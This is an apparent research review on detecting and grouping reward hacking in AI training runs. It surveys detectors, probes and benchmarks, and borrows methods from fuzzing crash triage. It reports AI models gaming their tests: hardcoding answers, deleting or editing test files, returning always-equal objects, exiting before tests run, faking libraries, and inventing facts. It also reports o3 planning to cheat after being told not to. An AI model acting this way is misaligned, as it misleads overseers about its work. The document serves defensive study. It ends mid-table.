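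How often a model cheats depends as much on the task as on the model, as o3's rates on HCAST and RE-Bench showed. Instructions made little difference on a task where o3 often cheated. METR added different warnings to the prompt and ran each version 20 times, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs after METR told it not to. When the prompt presented the work as scientific research with real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

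Published rates are therefore a poor substitute for a sample of one's own runs. Among 400 randomly chosen transcripts, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would produce about three cases, and one that cheats 62.8% of the time would produce about 250. Three cases in 400 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.2%. That range is narrow enough to tell whether a filter will return mostly exploits or mostly honest work when honest scores are light-tailed, but when they are heavy-tailed, the share of flagged runs that are exploits could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

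## Controlled tests of ways to detect reward hacking

Researchers can count a detector's misses and false alarms only if they plant the fault themselves or record the true reward alongside the proxy. Most such experiments tested detectors that use something other than the score, but their data often show whether the score alone would have been enough to detect the hacking.

### Nine rewards with known faults

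In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Some of the rewards gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one covered only part of the road. They trained each agent on a faulty reward while recording the true reward, and made the agents' neural networks between 100 and 10,000 times larger. With five of the nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

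In one of the sudden cases, the designer wants short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. The agent controls a few cars that have to join a busy highway from a side road. Agents with small neural networks merge their cars and slow the traffic slightly. Agents with large ones stop their cars on the side road, so the highway traffic never has to slow down. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average journey time because the people in those cars are stuck.

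Reward hacking may raise the score only slightly. Suppose 20 highway cars would travel at 20 metres per second if nobody merged, and one merging car slows everyone to 18. Stopping that car raises the average speed to about 19 metres per second. Better merging might also achieve this 6% gain.

In the four sudden cases, the proxy reward rose quickly as the true reward fell, so a forecast based on smaller networks would probably have detected the change. But when the traffic agents could control acceleration more finely, or the COVID agents received more test results, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

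Riverraid shows the opposite difficulty. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks generally flew better and earned more of both rewards. But some agents survived by using a bug that holds the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. Pan and colleagues count this proxy among the four that caused no misalignment, because the true reward did not fall as networks grew. A search for high proxy rewards would have returned both the agents that flew well and those that used the bug, and someone would have had to watch them play to tell them apart.

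The researchers also built Polynomaly, a test of detectors for situations where nobody can observe the true reward. It contains 74 trained agents, 38 of which one researcher labelled as problematic. A detector receives a trusted agent with an acceptable true reward and must identify the problematic ones. The three detectors that Pan and colleagues tried compare the actions that the trusted agent and the agent being checked would probably take in the same situation, without using the reward.

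They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic agent a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure how much two sets of action probabilities differ.

| Faulty reward | Problematic agents | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
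|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and the stopped cars in the third row defeat two of the three. The paper also gives F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$:

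$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

All three detectors reach an F1 of 0.824 on the first task, the same score as flagging all ten agents, which would give a precision of 70% and a recall of 100%. On two other tasks, the third detector also does no better than flagging everything.

### Outlying scores and stress tests

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of searching by score, which it includes as one of several detectors. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes from 15 simulated environments, mostly games and robot control, and found reward hacking in 21.3%. Together, six detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%.

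One of the six detectors looks only for outlying scores, defined as those more than three interquartile ranges above the third quartile or below the first. The interquartile range is the span of the middle half of the scores. If scores followed a normal distribution, the upper limit would be 4.7 standard deviations above the mean. The detector is meant to catch agents that exploit bugs in the environment, and Akter and colleagues report a precision of 75.1% and a recall of 79.8% for that category.

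These are good figures for such a simple rule, but they cover few episodes. Three other categories make up about 90% of the hacks, which leaves at most 47 bug exploits. An older version of the study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the results of removing each detector. Removing the outlier rule lowers overall recall only from 81.7% to 81.1%, so the other five detectors must catch nearly all the hacks it catches. The most useful of the six compares the proxy reward with the true reward, which can be available in a simulation but not in an ordinary task.

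About a quarter of the outlier rule's flags are wrong. If honest scores were normally distributed, a limit that far out would produce almost no false alarms in 2,156 episodes. So either the honest scores had heavier tails, or some of the flagged episodes contained hacks of another category.

All of these precision figures also depend on hacks being common. The six detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% when 21.3% of episodes contained hacks, which implies that they flag about 6% of episodes without hacks. If only 1% of episodes contained a hack, the same detectors would have a precision of about 12%.

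The 2026 version's appendix describes the six detectors as the source of the figures for simulated environments, and the 2025 version reports the same figures without any stress test. But the 2026 abstract attributes them to the stress test, which that version adds to its title. The evidence for the stress test itself comes from language models whose answers another model grades.

The test takes an answer and changes only its format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. The average drop in score over five such changes is $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$. Then it paraphrases or condenses the content five times while keeping the format, which gives $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$. It flags the answer if format accounts for more than about 60% of the combined drop:

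$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \varepsilon} > 0.6.$$

One pair of answers in the paper shows why changing the format might help detect reward hacking. The judge gave a repetitive answer full of headings 8.2 out of 10 and a clear summary 8.1, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9. The judge's scores were too close to tell the two apart, but changing the format lowered the first answer's score by 0.31 and the second's by only 0.08.

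The same pair exposes a flaw in the formula. Paraphrasing the repetitive answer raised its score by 0.12, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is negative and $G$ is 1.6, although Akter and colleagues say it lies between 0 and 1. If paraphrasing had raised the score by more than 0.31, $G$ would have been negative and the rule would have classified the answer as honest.

On 1,200 human-labelled answers, the stress test combined with two other detectors had a stated precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. These figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, while the averages over all eight are about 72% and 76%. The stress test alone caught only 12% to 18% of exploits that survive reformatting, such as confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations. Tracking agreement between the judge's scores and human scores caught 67% to 71% of these, but it requires people to score answers.

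### A judge with a planted weakness

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a monitor does better when it can see the score. They first built a reward with a known fault. One language model graded each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A second looked for a single irrelevant feature, such as a favoured word or a sentence of self-praise, and added a bonus:

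$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total and recorded the two parts separately. In six of eight training runs the model learned to collect the bonus, and typically the total went on rising while the clean score fell or stalled. In the other two it never discovered the feature.

Wang and colleagues count hacking as starting when the average bonus passes roughly 0.10 and the feature is common among the top-scoring answers. Since each bonus is worth 0.5, about a fifth of all answers already contain the feature by then. Hacking started anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training. It started earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers, where it is also hardest to notice.

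The detectors had access to the questions and answers but not the separate rewards. A fixed monitor was given three answers, along with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A second version, which was also given the total score, missed the hacking in the same three runs. In the other three, its dates for the hacking were off by a total of 300 steps, compared with 217 for the version without the score.

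Adding the score did not help this monitor, but the experiment provides little evidence about residuals because the monitor saw each score without a forecast to compare it with. The researchers also divided each run's scores by the largest one in the run. If the clean judge's scores stop at 1, as the paper's cut-offs suggest, any total above 1 must include the bonus, but the rescaling kept the monitor from seeing which totals were above 1.

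An agent that could choose what to read did much better. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down when it began. It found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. It cost about 5 cents per run, compared with 0.3 cents for the fixed monitor. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also found hacking in all six runs but dated its start less accurately. The comparison left out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't show how often any of these detectors would raise a false alarm.

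### Reading the finished work

In coding tasks, a detector can read the program itself. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test cases in a file the agents could read and edit. They looked for hacks by keeping back some test cases as hidden tests, watching for changes to the test files, and asking language models to judge the submitted code.

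Many attempts to cheat did not raise the score. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hardcoded answers three times, and two of those programs failed the visible tests. In another 30 cases it submitted a partial solution, such as a program that solves small inputs and prints zero for all large ones, and 24 of these also failed. A search for high scores could therefore have found at most 7 of the 33 attempts.

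Hidden tests are a second, independent measure of the true reward, so a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is suspicious. Across the three agents, nine programs on the sound problems did this. Five were hacks or partial solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's partial solutions also passed the hidden tests, because the benchmark's test cases were poorly distributed and the hidden ones came from the same set.

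Gabor and colleagues found that language model judges were highly effective on clear cases and that adding hidden tests helped little. Their evidence is stronger on false alarms than on misses. They reviewed 27 cases that at least one method had flagged, spot-checked some of the others, and assumed the rest were honest, so a hack that fooled every method could have been counted as honest work.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, wanted hacks that are harder to spot. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them honest, with an average length of 26 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations on request, covering 54 kinds of exploit, and three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth. The conversations are realistic but invented, and they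 have no rewards attached, so they can't be used to test whether searching for high rewards finds hacks.

When models judged one conversation at a time, the best of them, GPT-5.2, scored 45%. The paper calls this a detection rate, but it is a macro F1, the average of the F1 for hacks and the F1 for honest work, rather than the share of hacks caught. On the full set, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 33%, and one that flagged conversations by coin toss would score about 50%. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about one hack in eight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly, flagging very few conversations, all of which were hacks.

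GPT-5.2's detection rate rose to 63% when it saw several conversations together. Deshpande and colleagues borrowed this idea from GRPO, which compares attempts in groups. Most of the improvement in naming the type of hack came from increasing the group from one conversation to five, with a smaller gain from increasing it to ten. The models also did better when more of the group was honest, up to 90%, the highest share tested. A detector that relies on contrast therefore has the same weakness as the group mean, because once most attempts use the exploit, it has few honest attempts to compare against. GRPO groups contain attempts at a single task, while these conversations were written separately, so the benefit in training could be larger or smaller.

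The models were fairly good at naming interference with tests but still poor at naming leaked information or misused tools, where the reader has to work out what the user intended. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user had accepted the result. A reward residual at least avoids that mistake, because it doesn't depend on what anyone in the transcript thought of the work.

### When no honest attempt can pass

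The other nine EvilGenie problems had faulty tests, and they show that a pass can be much stronger evidence of reward hacking when an honest solution is unlikely to pass. One of them asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. When the input is 1, any positive whole number paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1, which an honest program would almost never print.

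OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, passed the visible tests on seven of these nine problems, and in four of the seven it had hardcoded answers. On the 145 sound problems, it passed 114 times and hardcoded once. Hacks therefore made up more than half of its passes on the faulty problems, compared with under 1% on the sound ones, partly because honest passes were rarer and partly because the agent cheated far more often when the tests were hard to pass honestly. Some honest passes remained because some of the faulty tests follow a rule that a programmer might guess, such as requiring the first valid answer in alphabetical order.

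ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions has to fail, so any pass must be an exploit. Because an honest pass is impossible, the residual of a pass becomes infinite. This is the limiting case of a surprising gain, in which the score is enough to confirm the exploit without reading the transcript.

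Someone still has to read a pass on an impossible task to learn how the exploit works. According to Deshpande and colleagues, ImpossibleBench covers tricks such as changing the tests, redefining how Python compares two values and hardcoding outputs. A lab could mix a few impossible tasks into ordinary training and check each pass, as long as it didn't reward those passes. The lab would find exploits that also work on ordinary tasks, such as a test file that agents can edit. But agents cheat more when a task is impossible, so the pass rate on these tasks would overstate how often they cheat elsewhere. Impossible tasks also contain no honest successes, so they can test a detector's recall but not its false alarms.

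### Three exploits and their scores

Whether a score reveals an exploit depends on how the reward is built. Three training environments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) illustrate this. In each, Qwen3-4B learned to hack its reward without being prompted to.

In the coding environment, the model can replace the function that runs the tests with its own version. A program that does this successfully gets the same reward as a correct solution. The untrained model solves about 20% of the problems, so a pass initially has a residual of 2, whether the program solved the problem or replaced the function.

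In the medical environment, a patient asks a question and suggests a diagnosis. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with a physician's and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient. The exploit is to agree with the patient, which earns less than a correct honest answer. If honest answers are right a quarter of the time and otherwise earn nothing, the exploit's residual is only about 0.6, which is too low for any useful threshold on high scores to catch.

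The third environment asks for a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. Its reward has separate parts for detail, correctness and quality, each between 0 and 1. Detail is the number of factual claims divided by 15, capped at 1, and correctness is the share of claims that a short extract from Wikipedia supports. The planted fault was to count detail twice. The model responded by inventing precise dates, places and awards.

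| Part of the reward | Before training | After training, equal weights | After training, detail counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.96 | At most about 1.40 | 1.46 |

The total also includes a small penalty for very simple writing. Before training, a typical biography made four or five claims, about one of which was supported. After training, a typical biography from the hacking model made about 14 claims, one or two of which were supported. The model's total rose from 0.96 to 1.46, slightly more than honest training achieved. Someone who looked only at this total would have judged the training a success.

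With detail counted twice, the total rose from 1.26 to 2.42, so a forecast fixed at the start might have flagged the increase. It would also have flagged genuine improvement, and it could not have shown what had changed.

The separate parts tell the two runs apart immediately. In honest training all three rose. In the hacking run, detail rose by 0.66 while correctness fell by 0.12 and quality by 0.08. This suggests computing a residual for each part $j$ of the reward,

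$$r_j = \frac{R_j - \hat{R}_j}{s_j},$$

and flagging episodes in which one part is far above its forecast while another is below. The calculation is almost free, because the scorer already produces the parts and only has to save them.

Wong and colleagues did not propose or test such a rule. Their labels cannot test it fairly because they count a biography as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20, so a rule based on those two scores is bound to match them. A fair test would need people to label the biographies without seeing the scores. The rule would also flag legitimate trade-offs, since a writer who includes more facts will usually get more of them wrong. It would miss an exploit that raises every part of the reward at once, and it would not help when the reward is a single pass or fail.

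### Reading the model's activations

The same study tested probes, small classifiers applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. A probe doesn't need a score, so it could in principle catch an exploit that scores no higher than honest work. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on general examples of deception and flattery and another on examples of the coding exploit. They then tried both on coding answers they had checked by running the real tests.

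In the table below, the last column uses Bayes' rule to estimate the precision if 1% of episodes contained the exploit.

| Probe | Exploits flagged | Honest answers flagged | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 14% |
| General, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 5% |
| General, lenient threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 2% |
| Trained on this exploit | 92% | About 6% | About 14% |

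The probe trained on the exploit catches seven times as many cases as the general one, at about the same precision. But training such a probe requires examples of the exploit. If the exploit produced a few high scores on hard problems, a search of surprising gains could supply those examples. The probe could then look for the same exploit on easy problems, where a pass is not surprising. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack.

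### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it needs | Result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions compared with a trusted agent's (Pan and colleagues) | An agent known to behave acceptably | AUROC from 45% to 89% | Confuses a new strategy with a bad one |
| Outlying scores (Akter and colleagues) | A record of ordinary scores | 75% precision and 80% recall on bug exploits | Exploits with ordinary scores |
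| Stress test with two other detectors (Akter and colleagues) | Ten altered copies of each answer, and some human scores | About 72% precision and 76% recall | The stress test alone misses most exploits that survive reformatting |
| Monitor at fixed steps (Wang and colleagues) | A few answers from each step | Found 3 of 6 runs, with or without the score | Slow changes in style |
| Agent comparing steps (Wang and colleagues) | Logs of the whole training run | Found 6 of 6 runs | False alarms not measured |
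| Hidden tests (Gabor and colleagues) | Spare test cases | 5 of 9 flags correct | Gaps that both sets of tests share |
| Model reading several episodes (Deshpande and colleagues) | Other episodes, preferably honest | Macro F1 of 63%, against 45% for single episodes | Exploits that depend on what the user wanted |
| Pass on an impossible task (ImpossibleBench) | Tests that contradict the instructions | Every pass is an exploit | Exploits that work only on ordinary tasks |
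| General probe (Wong and colleagues) | Access to activations | 51% recall, with 9.6% of honest answers flagged | Exploits unlike the training examples |
| Residuals on parts of the reward | A reward with separate parts | Untested | Exploits that raise every part |

The rows come from different tasks with different shares of hacks, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. A fair ranking would apply several methods to the same episodes and have people read the same number of episodes selected by each. None of these experiments does this with reward residuals. Akter and colleagues' outlier rule comes closest, but it compares each score with the overall distribution of scores, not with a forecast for the particular task and agent. METR compared a score filter with a monitor on the same runs, but found only five hacks.

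The planted-bonus environment would suit such a test well, because it records which answers earned the bonus and Wang and colleagues have published the code. One could rank the answers by residual, once against the group mean and once against the average of an early copy of the model, and have a monitor rank the same answers by how suspicious they look. One could then count the bonus answers in each method's top hundred to see which method finds more, and check the overlap to see whether they find the same ones. Repeating the count at several stages of training would show how soon the residuals fade as the exploit spreads. The two runs in which the model never found the planted feature would show how many honest answers each method flags.

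## Grouping episodes that use the same exploit

Sorting flagged episodes by exploit would let someone read a few from each group instead of all of them. Fuzzing researchers, who similarly sort crashes by the bug that caused them, have found that the quick methods make large errors, both splitting crashes from one bug into several groups and putting crashes from different bugs in the same group.

### Sorting crashes by path or by call stack

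AFL, a widely used fuzzer, sorts crashes by coverage profile, which records the jumps the program made between blocks of its code. It treats a crash as new if the profile includes a jump found in no earlier crash, or lacks a jump found in every earlier crash.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this rule counting one bug as two. A program checks whether its input starts with "a", then calls the same faulty function either way. AFL counts two bugs because the inputs take different branches. The rule can also merge bugs. Suppose a program copies a person's name and then their town into fixed-size spaces in memory, on consecutive lines of code, without checking either length. A long name and a long town can crash the program by the same path. These are two bugs, because each copy needs its own length check, but AFL keeps only the first crash.

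The other common method uses the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed, each called by the next one down. A stack hash turns the top names, usually three to five, into a short code, and crashes with the same code go into one group. Klees and colleagues describe two functions, `f` and `g`, that both call `format`, which damages a piece of text. `format` then calls `prepare`, which calls `output`, where the program crashes. A hash of the top three names puts all these crashes in one group. A hash of the top five includes `f` or `g`, so it puts crashes from the same bug into two groups. A hash of the top two includes only `output` and `prepare`, so the group would also include crashes caused by any other function that damages text before passing it to `prepare`.

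### 57,142 crashes from nine bugs

To measure these errors, Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility for C++ programmers, with AFL and a faster variant called AFLFast. Repeated 24-hour runs produced 57,142 crashing inputs, all distinct according to their coverage profiles. Developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions of the program, one for each later change to its source code. They ran every input on every version. When an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they attributed the crash to the bug that the change had fixed.

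A change can also stop a crash by accident, for example by rearranging memory. So the researchers compiled each version with extra checks that report memory errors even when the program doesn't crash. They also read every fix to see whether it repaired more than one bug, and split one large batch of changes into five fixes.

They ended up with nine bugs. Coverage profiles had counted 57,044 distinct crashes for them, which Klees and colleagues put at 6,339 times too many. Stack hashes of the top three functions gave 595, or 66 times too many. The errors varied greatly between bugs:

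| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes that also matched other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A shared hash can hide a bug completely. In a study by Klees and colleagues, both of bug G's hashes also matched crashes from other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of bug G. They report that about 16% of hashes were shared between bugs, but that figure counts a shared hash once for every bug it matches. If each hash is counted only once, their table implies that at most about 10% were shared.

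Miscounting also distorts comparisons. AFLFast produced far more "unique" crashes than AFL but found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference could have been due to chance. A lab that compared two agents by counting flagged episodes could make the same mistake, since one agent might repeat a single exploit more often.

### Grouping by similarity and by re-running

GPTrace, a tool that Herter and colleagues built, groups similar crashes without requiring an exact match. For each crash, it collects the full stack trace, a shorter version without the functions' arguments, and an AddressSanitizer report, which describes memory errors. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. GPTrace scales the three embeddings to the same magnitude, adds them entry by entry, and groups crashes whose sums are close together.

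Herter and colleagues measured splitting and merging separately. If $L_i$ is the set of crashes that bug $i$ caused, $C_j$ is the $j$-th group a tool produced and $N$ is the number of crashes, then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i |L_i \cap C_j|, \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |L_i \cap C_j|.$$

Purity falls when a group mixes bugs, and inverse purity falls when a bug is spread over several groups. The F-measure combines the two. These are the averages over 14 programs:

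| Method | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure | Surplus groups per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 98% | 94% | 94% | 0.8 |
| Stack hashing (Crashwalk) | 98% | 69% | 76% | 24.9 |
| Code blocks linked to crashing (DeFault) | 82% | 97% | 82% | 0.6 |
| Shortest crashing paths (Igor) | 78% | 83% | 72% | 0.6 |

GPTrace therefore removes most of the duplicates that stack hashing leaves, without mixing more bugs together. It did worst on xmllint, a program with eight bugs whose crashes follow long and very similar paths. It produced 22 groups for xmllint and mixed some bugs together, while stack hashing produced 825 groups. All 14 programs are well known, and the language model's training data probably included text about them, so GPTrace may do less well on unfamiliar software.

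When several groupings look about equally good, GPTrace chooses the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues reason that if this merges different bugs into one group, a bug that gets overlooked will probably turn up again after developers fix the others. This reasoning is weaker for episodes from a training run, because the agent keeps learning an overlooked exploit in the meantime, so it is better to accept a few extra groups when sorting them.

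*FuzzerAid* (Kallingal Joshy and Le, 2022) groups crashes by running code instead of comparing descriptions. It cuts the program down to a small piece that still crashes, runs other crashing inputs on that piece, and groups the inputs that cause the same failure. It then merges groups whose pieces are nearly the same. It sorted 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs into 17 groups, while five settings of existing tools produced between 40 and 1,276 groups. It failed to place 25 crashes but put none in the wrong group.

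Simple signatures remain in use despite these results. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, identifies a crash by its type and up to three function names, even though this can count one defect several times.

### Same exploit, same repair

Klees and colleagues could count errors because they defined a bug without relying on any signature. Under their definition, two inputs trigger the same bug if the same minimal fix stops both from crashing the program. Similarly, two episodes use the same exploit if the same minimal repair to the task or scorer removes the excess reward from both.

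Let $R_k(e)$ be the return of episode $e$ after repair $k$. The repair covers the episode if the residual no longer exceeds the threshold $t$:

$$\frac{R_k(e) - \hat{R}(e)}{s} \le t.$$

The repair must also leave the scores of honest episodes unchanged, because otherwise a scorer that gave every episode zero would count as a repair for every exploit. A repair is "minimal" if leaving out any part of it would bring back the excess reward.

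Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PatchIsland*, used a similar rule in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in which automated systems found and fixed software bugs. Their system replayed each new crash on copies of the program that contained its earlier patches, and treated the crash as a duplicate if a patch stopped it. In the final, this reduced 99 crashing inputs for planted bugs to 27 patches. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the wider contest entry, reports 117 crashing inputs, of which 47 remained after a first round of removing duplicates and 45 after a second.

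Grouping by repair depends on the quality of the repairs. When a new patch also stops the crashes that an older one fixed, the system merges the two, and Kim and colleagues warn that this can produce a "superman patch" that covers several unrelated bugs. A patch can also stop a crash by deleting the function where it happens. The organisers checked the system's 42 patches by hand and accepted 31. Similarly, a bad repair to a scorer could ban one suspicious command without fixing the underlying fault.

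Exploits that look different can depend on the same fault. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes two runs on BountyBench, where an agent has to write a program that demonstrates a security flaw. The scorer checks only that the program succeeds on the flawed software and fails on the patched version. In one run, the agent's program searched the source code for the flawed line, then staged a demonstration that didn't use the software. In the other, a library blocked the attack, so the agent replaced the library with a fake one that allowed it. A scorer that checked whether the attack worked on the real, unmodified software would probably reject both.

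One label can also cover many faults. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 exploit episodes from 331 tasks and sorts them by the agent's strategy. The largest category, with 2,243 episodes, is the "hollow implementation", which passes every test but contains no meaningful logic. Each task has its own tests, so fixing the faults behind this category could take hundreds of separate repairs.

An episode can also belong to several groups. *BenchShield* (2026) reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, and 80 of those contained more than one independent exploit. The o3 routine that copied the scorer's answer and disabled its timer is another example, since repairing the timer would not stop the copying. Another paper called *SoK*, a review of the AI Cyber Challenge, reports that four of the contest's systems looked for the smallest set of patches that covered all their crashes. The same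 calculation would work for overlapping groups of episodes.

Sometimes more than one repair would stop an exploit. In 110 of the exploits that *BenchShield* covers, the agent used one weakness to get in and another to change the outcome, and in 106 of these the two weaknesses were of different kinds. If two exploits enter through the same unprotected folder but change different parts of the scorer, they count as one when grouped by the folder repair and as two when grouped by the scorer repairs. Klees and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with software, where deciding what counts as a distinct bug is partly a matter of judgment.

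### Rescoring stored episodes

To apply this definition, someone reads one flagged episode, finds the exploit and repairs the scorer. They then run the repaired scorer on the saved output of every other flagged episode, along with a sample of honest ones. Flagged episodes that lose their excess reward go in the same group as the first. The person then picks one of the remaining flagged episodes and repeats the process until none are left. Rescoring usually takes much less compute than running the agent again, and the person has to read only one episode carefully for each exploit.

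False alarms limit how much grouping reduces the reader's work, because no repair removes the reward from an honest success. In the earlier example with normal residuals, the search flagged 84 episodes that used exploits and 135 honest ones. If the 84 used only four different exploits, the reader would still have to examine up to 139 episodes instead of 219. Grouping reduces the work much more when most flagged episodes are real exploits.

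Rescoring works best when the repair changes only how the scorer treats finished work. If the repair changes the task itself, the agent might have acted differently. Commit0 is a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) found that agents were copying the original code from the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history and reran the test, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which suggests that it was now doing work it had skipped. Giving its copied solutions zero instead of rerunning the test would have been unfair, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

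One could still group such episodes without knowing their honest scores, by replaying each agent's saved commands in the repaired task and finding the first command that returns something different. If that command retrieved the answer in the original episode, the episode belongs to the group. This would not work well for an agent that saw its score during the episode and changed its approach in response. For instance, an agent that tuned a GPU routine against a broken timer might have written a different routine if the timer had worked.

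Rescoring also depends on what the evaluator saved. According to *BenchShield*, the ordinary records of a run are almost never enough to tell whether an attempted exploit affected the reward. Annotators could judge many unsuccessful attempts only because they had the scorer's output and reward records. A lab that wants to rescore episodes later should therefore save the final files, the scorer's logs and the exact version of the scorer.

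### Signatures for episodes

Someone has to understand at least one episode before writing a repair, so a rough first grouping is still useful. Each kind of information that testers use to group crashes has a possible counterpart for episodes. The signatures below are proposals, and the tests described after the table cover only parts of them.

| Proposed signature | Counterpart for crashes | Exploits it could group | Exploits it could confuse |
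|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the scorer's code ran | Coverage profile | Those that skip the comparison with the correct answer | Different tricks that pass through the normal code |
| Which files and commands the agent used | Functions on the call stack | Edits to the same test file | Harmless and harmful edits to one file |
| Which part of the reward rose | Type of memory error | Answers padded with invented facts | Any two exploits that raise the same part |
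| A summary of the decisive action | Embedding of the crash report | The same trick in different programming languages | Similar tricks that need separate repairs |

Grouping episodes by the scorer's execution path may split the same fault into fewer groups than AFL's coverage profiles do. A scorer is often a short program with few branches, so agents have fewer ways to reach a given fault. But this method can't separate exploits that leave the scorer's path unchanged, such as copying an answer from a file.

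*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) assigns runs to six categories using signatures based on command logs, files read and written, changes to protected files, and differences that appear when the grader recomputes a result. When a run fits several categories, a fixed rule picks the main one. The categories are too broad to identify individual exploits. For example, one covers any solution tailored to the visible tests, whether it hardcodes answers or checks the name of the input file.

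Other researchers have clustered answers, but only into two groups. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) represents each answer by its gradients, which measure how training on that answer would change the model. A clustering algorithm then splits the answers into two groups, and an expert reads samples to decide which group contains the reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) divides answers by a measure of reasoning effort and asks a language model to compare the two groups and name the loophole. Both methods could help a reader find suspicious answers, but neither separates the answers by exploit.

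### Twelve episodes, three signatures, two repairs

Suppose a coding task has 20 tests, and the scorer awards 100 points if no test reports a failure. The forecast is 40 points, but twelve episodes score 100, so a search for unexpectedly high rewards flags all twelve.

In five of the episodes, the agent's program exits with a success code before the first test runs. In four, the agent deletes the test file. In the other three, the program returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every test passes. If each episode's signature records which files the agent changed and whether the scorer compared any answers, the episodes form three groups, one for each exploit.

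| Episodes | What the agent did | Test file changed? | Answers compared? | Score after repair A | Score after repair B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Shut down before the tests | No | No | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | Deleted the test file | Yes | No | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | Returned an object equal to anything | No | Yes | 100 | 0 |

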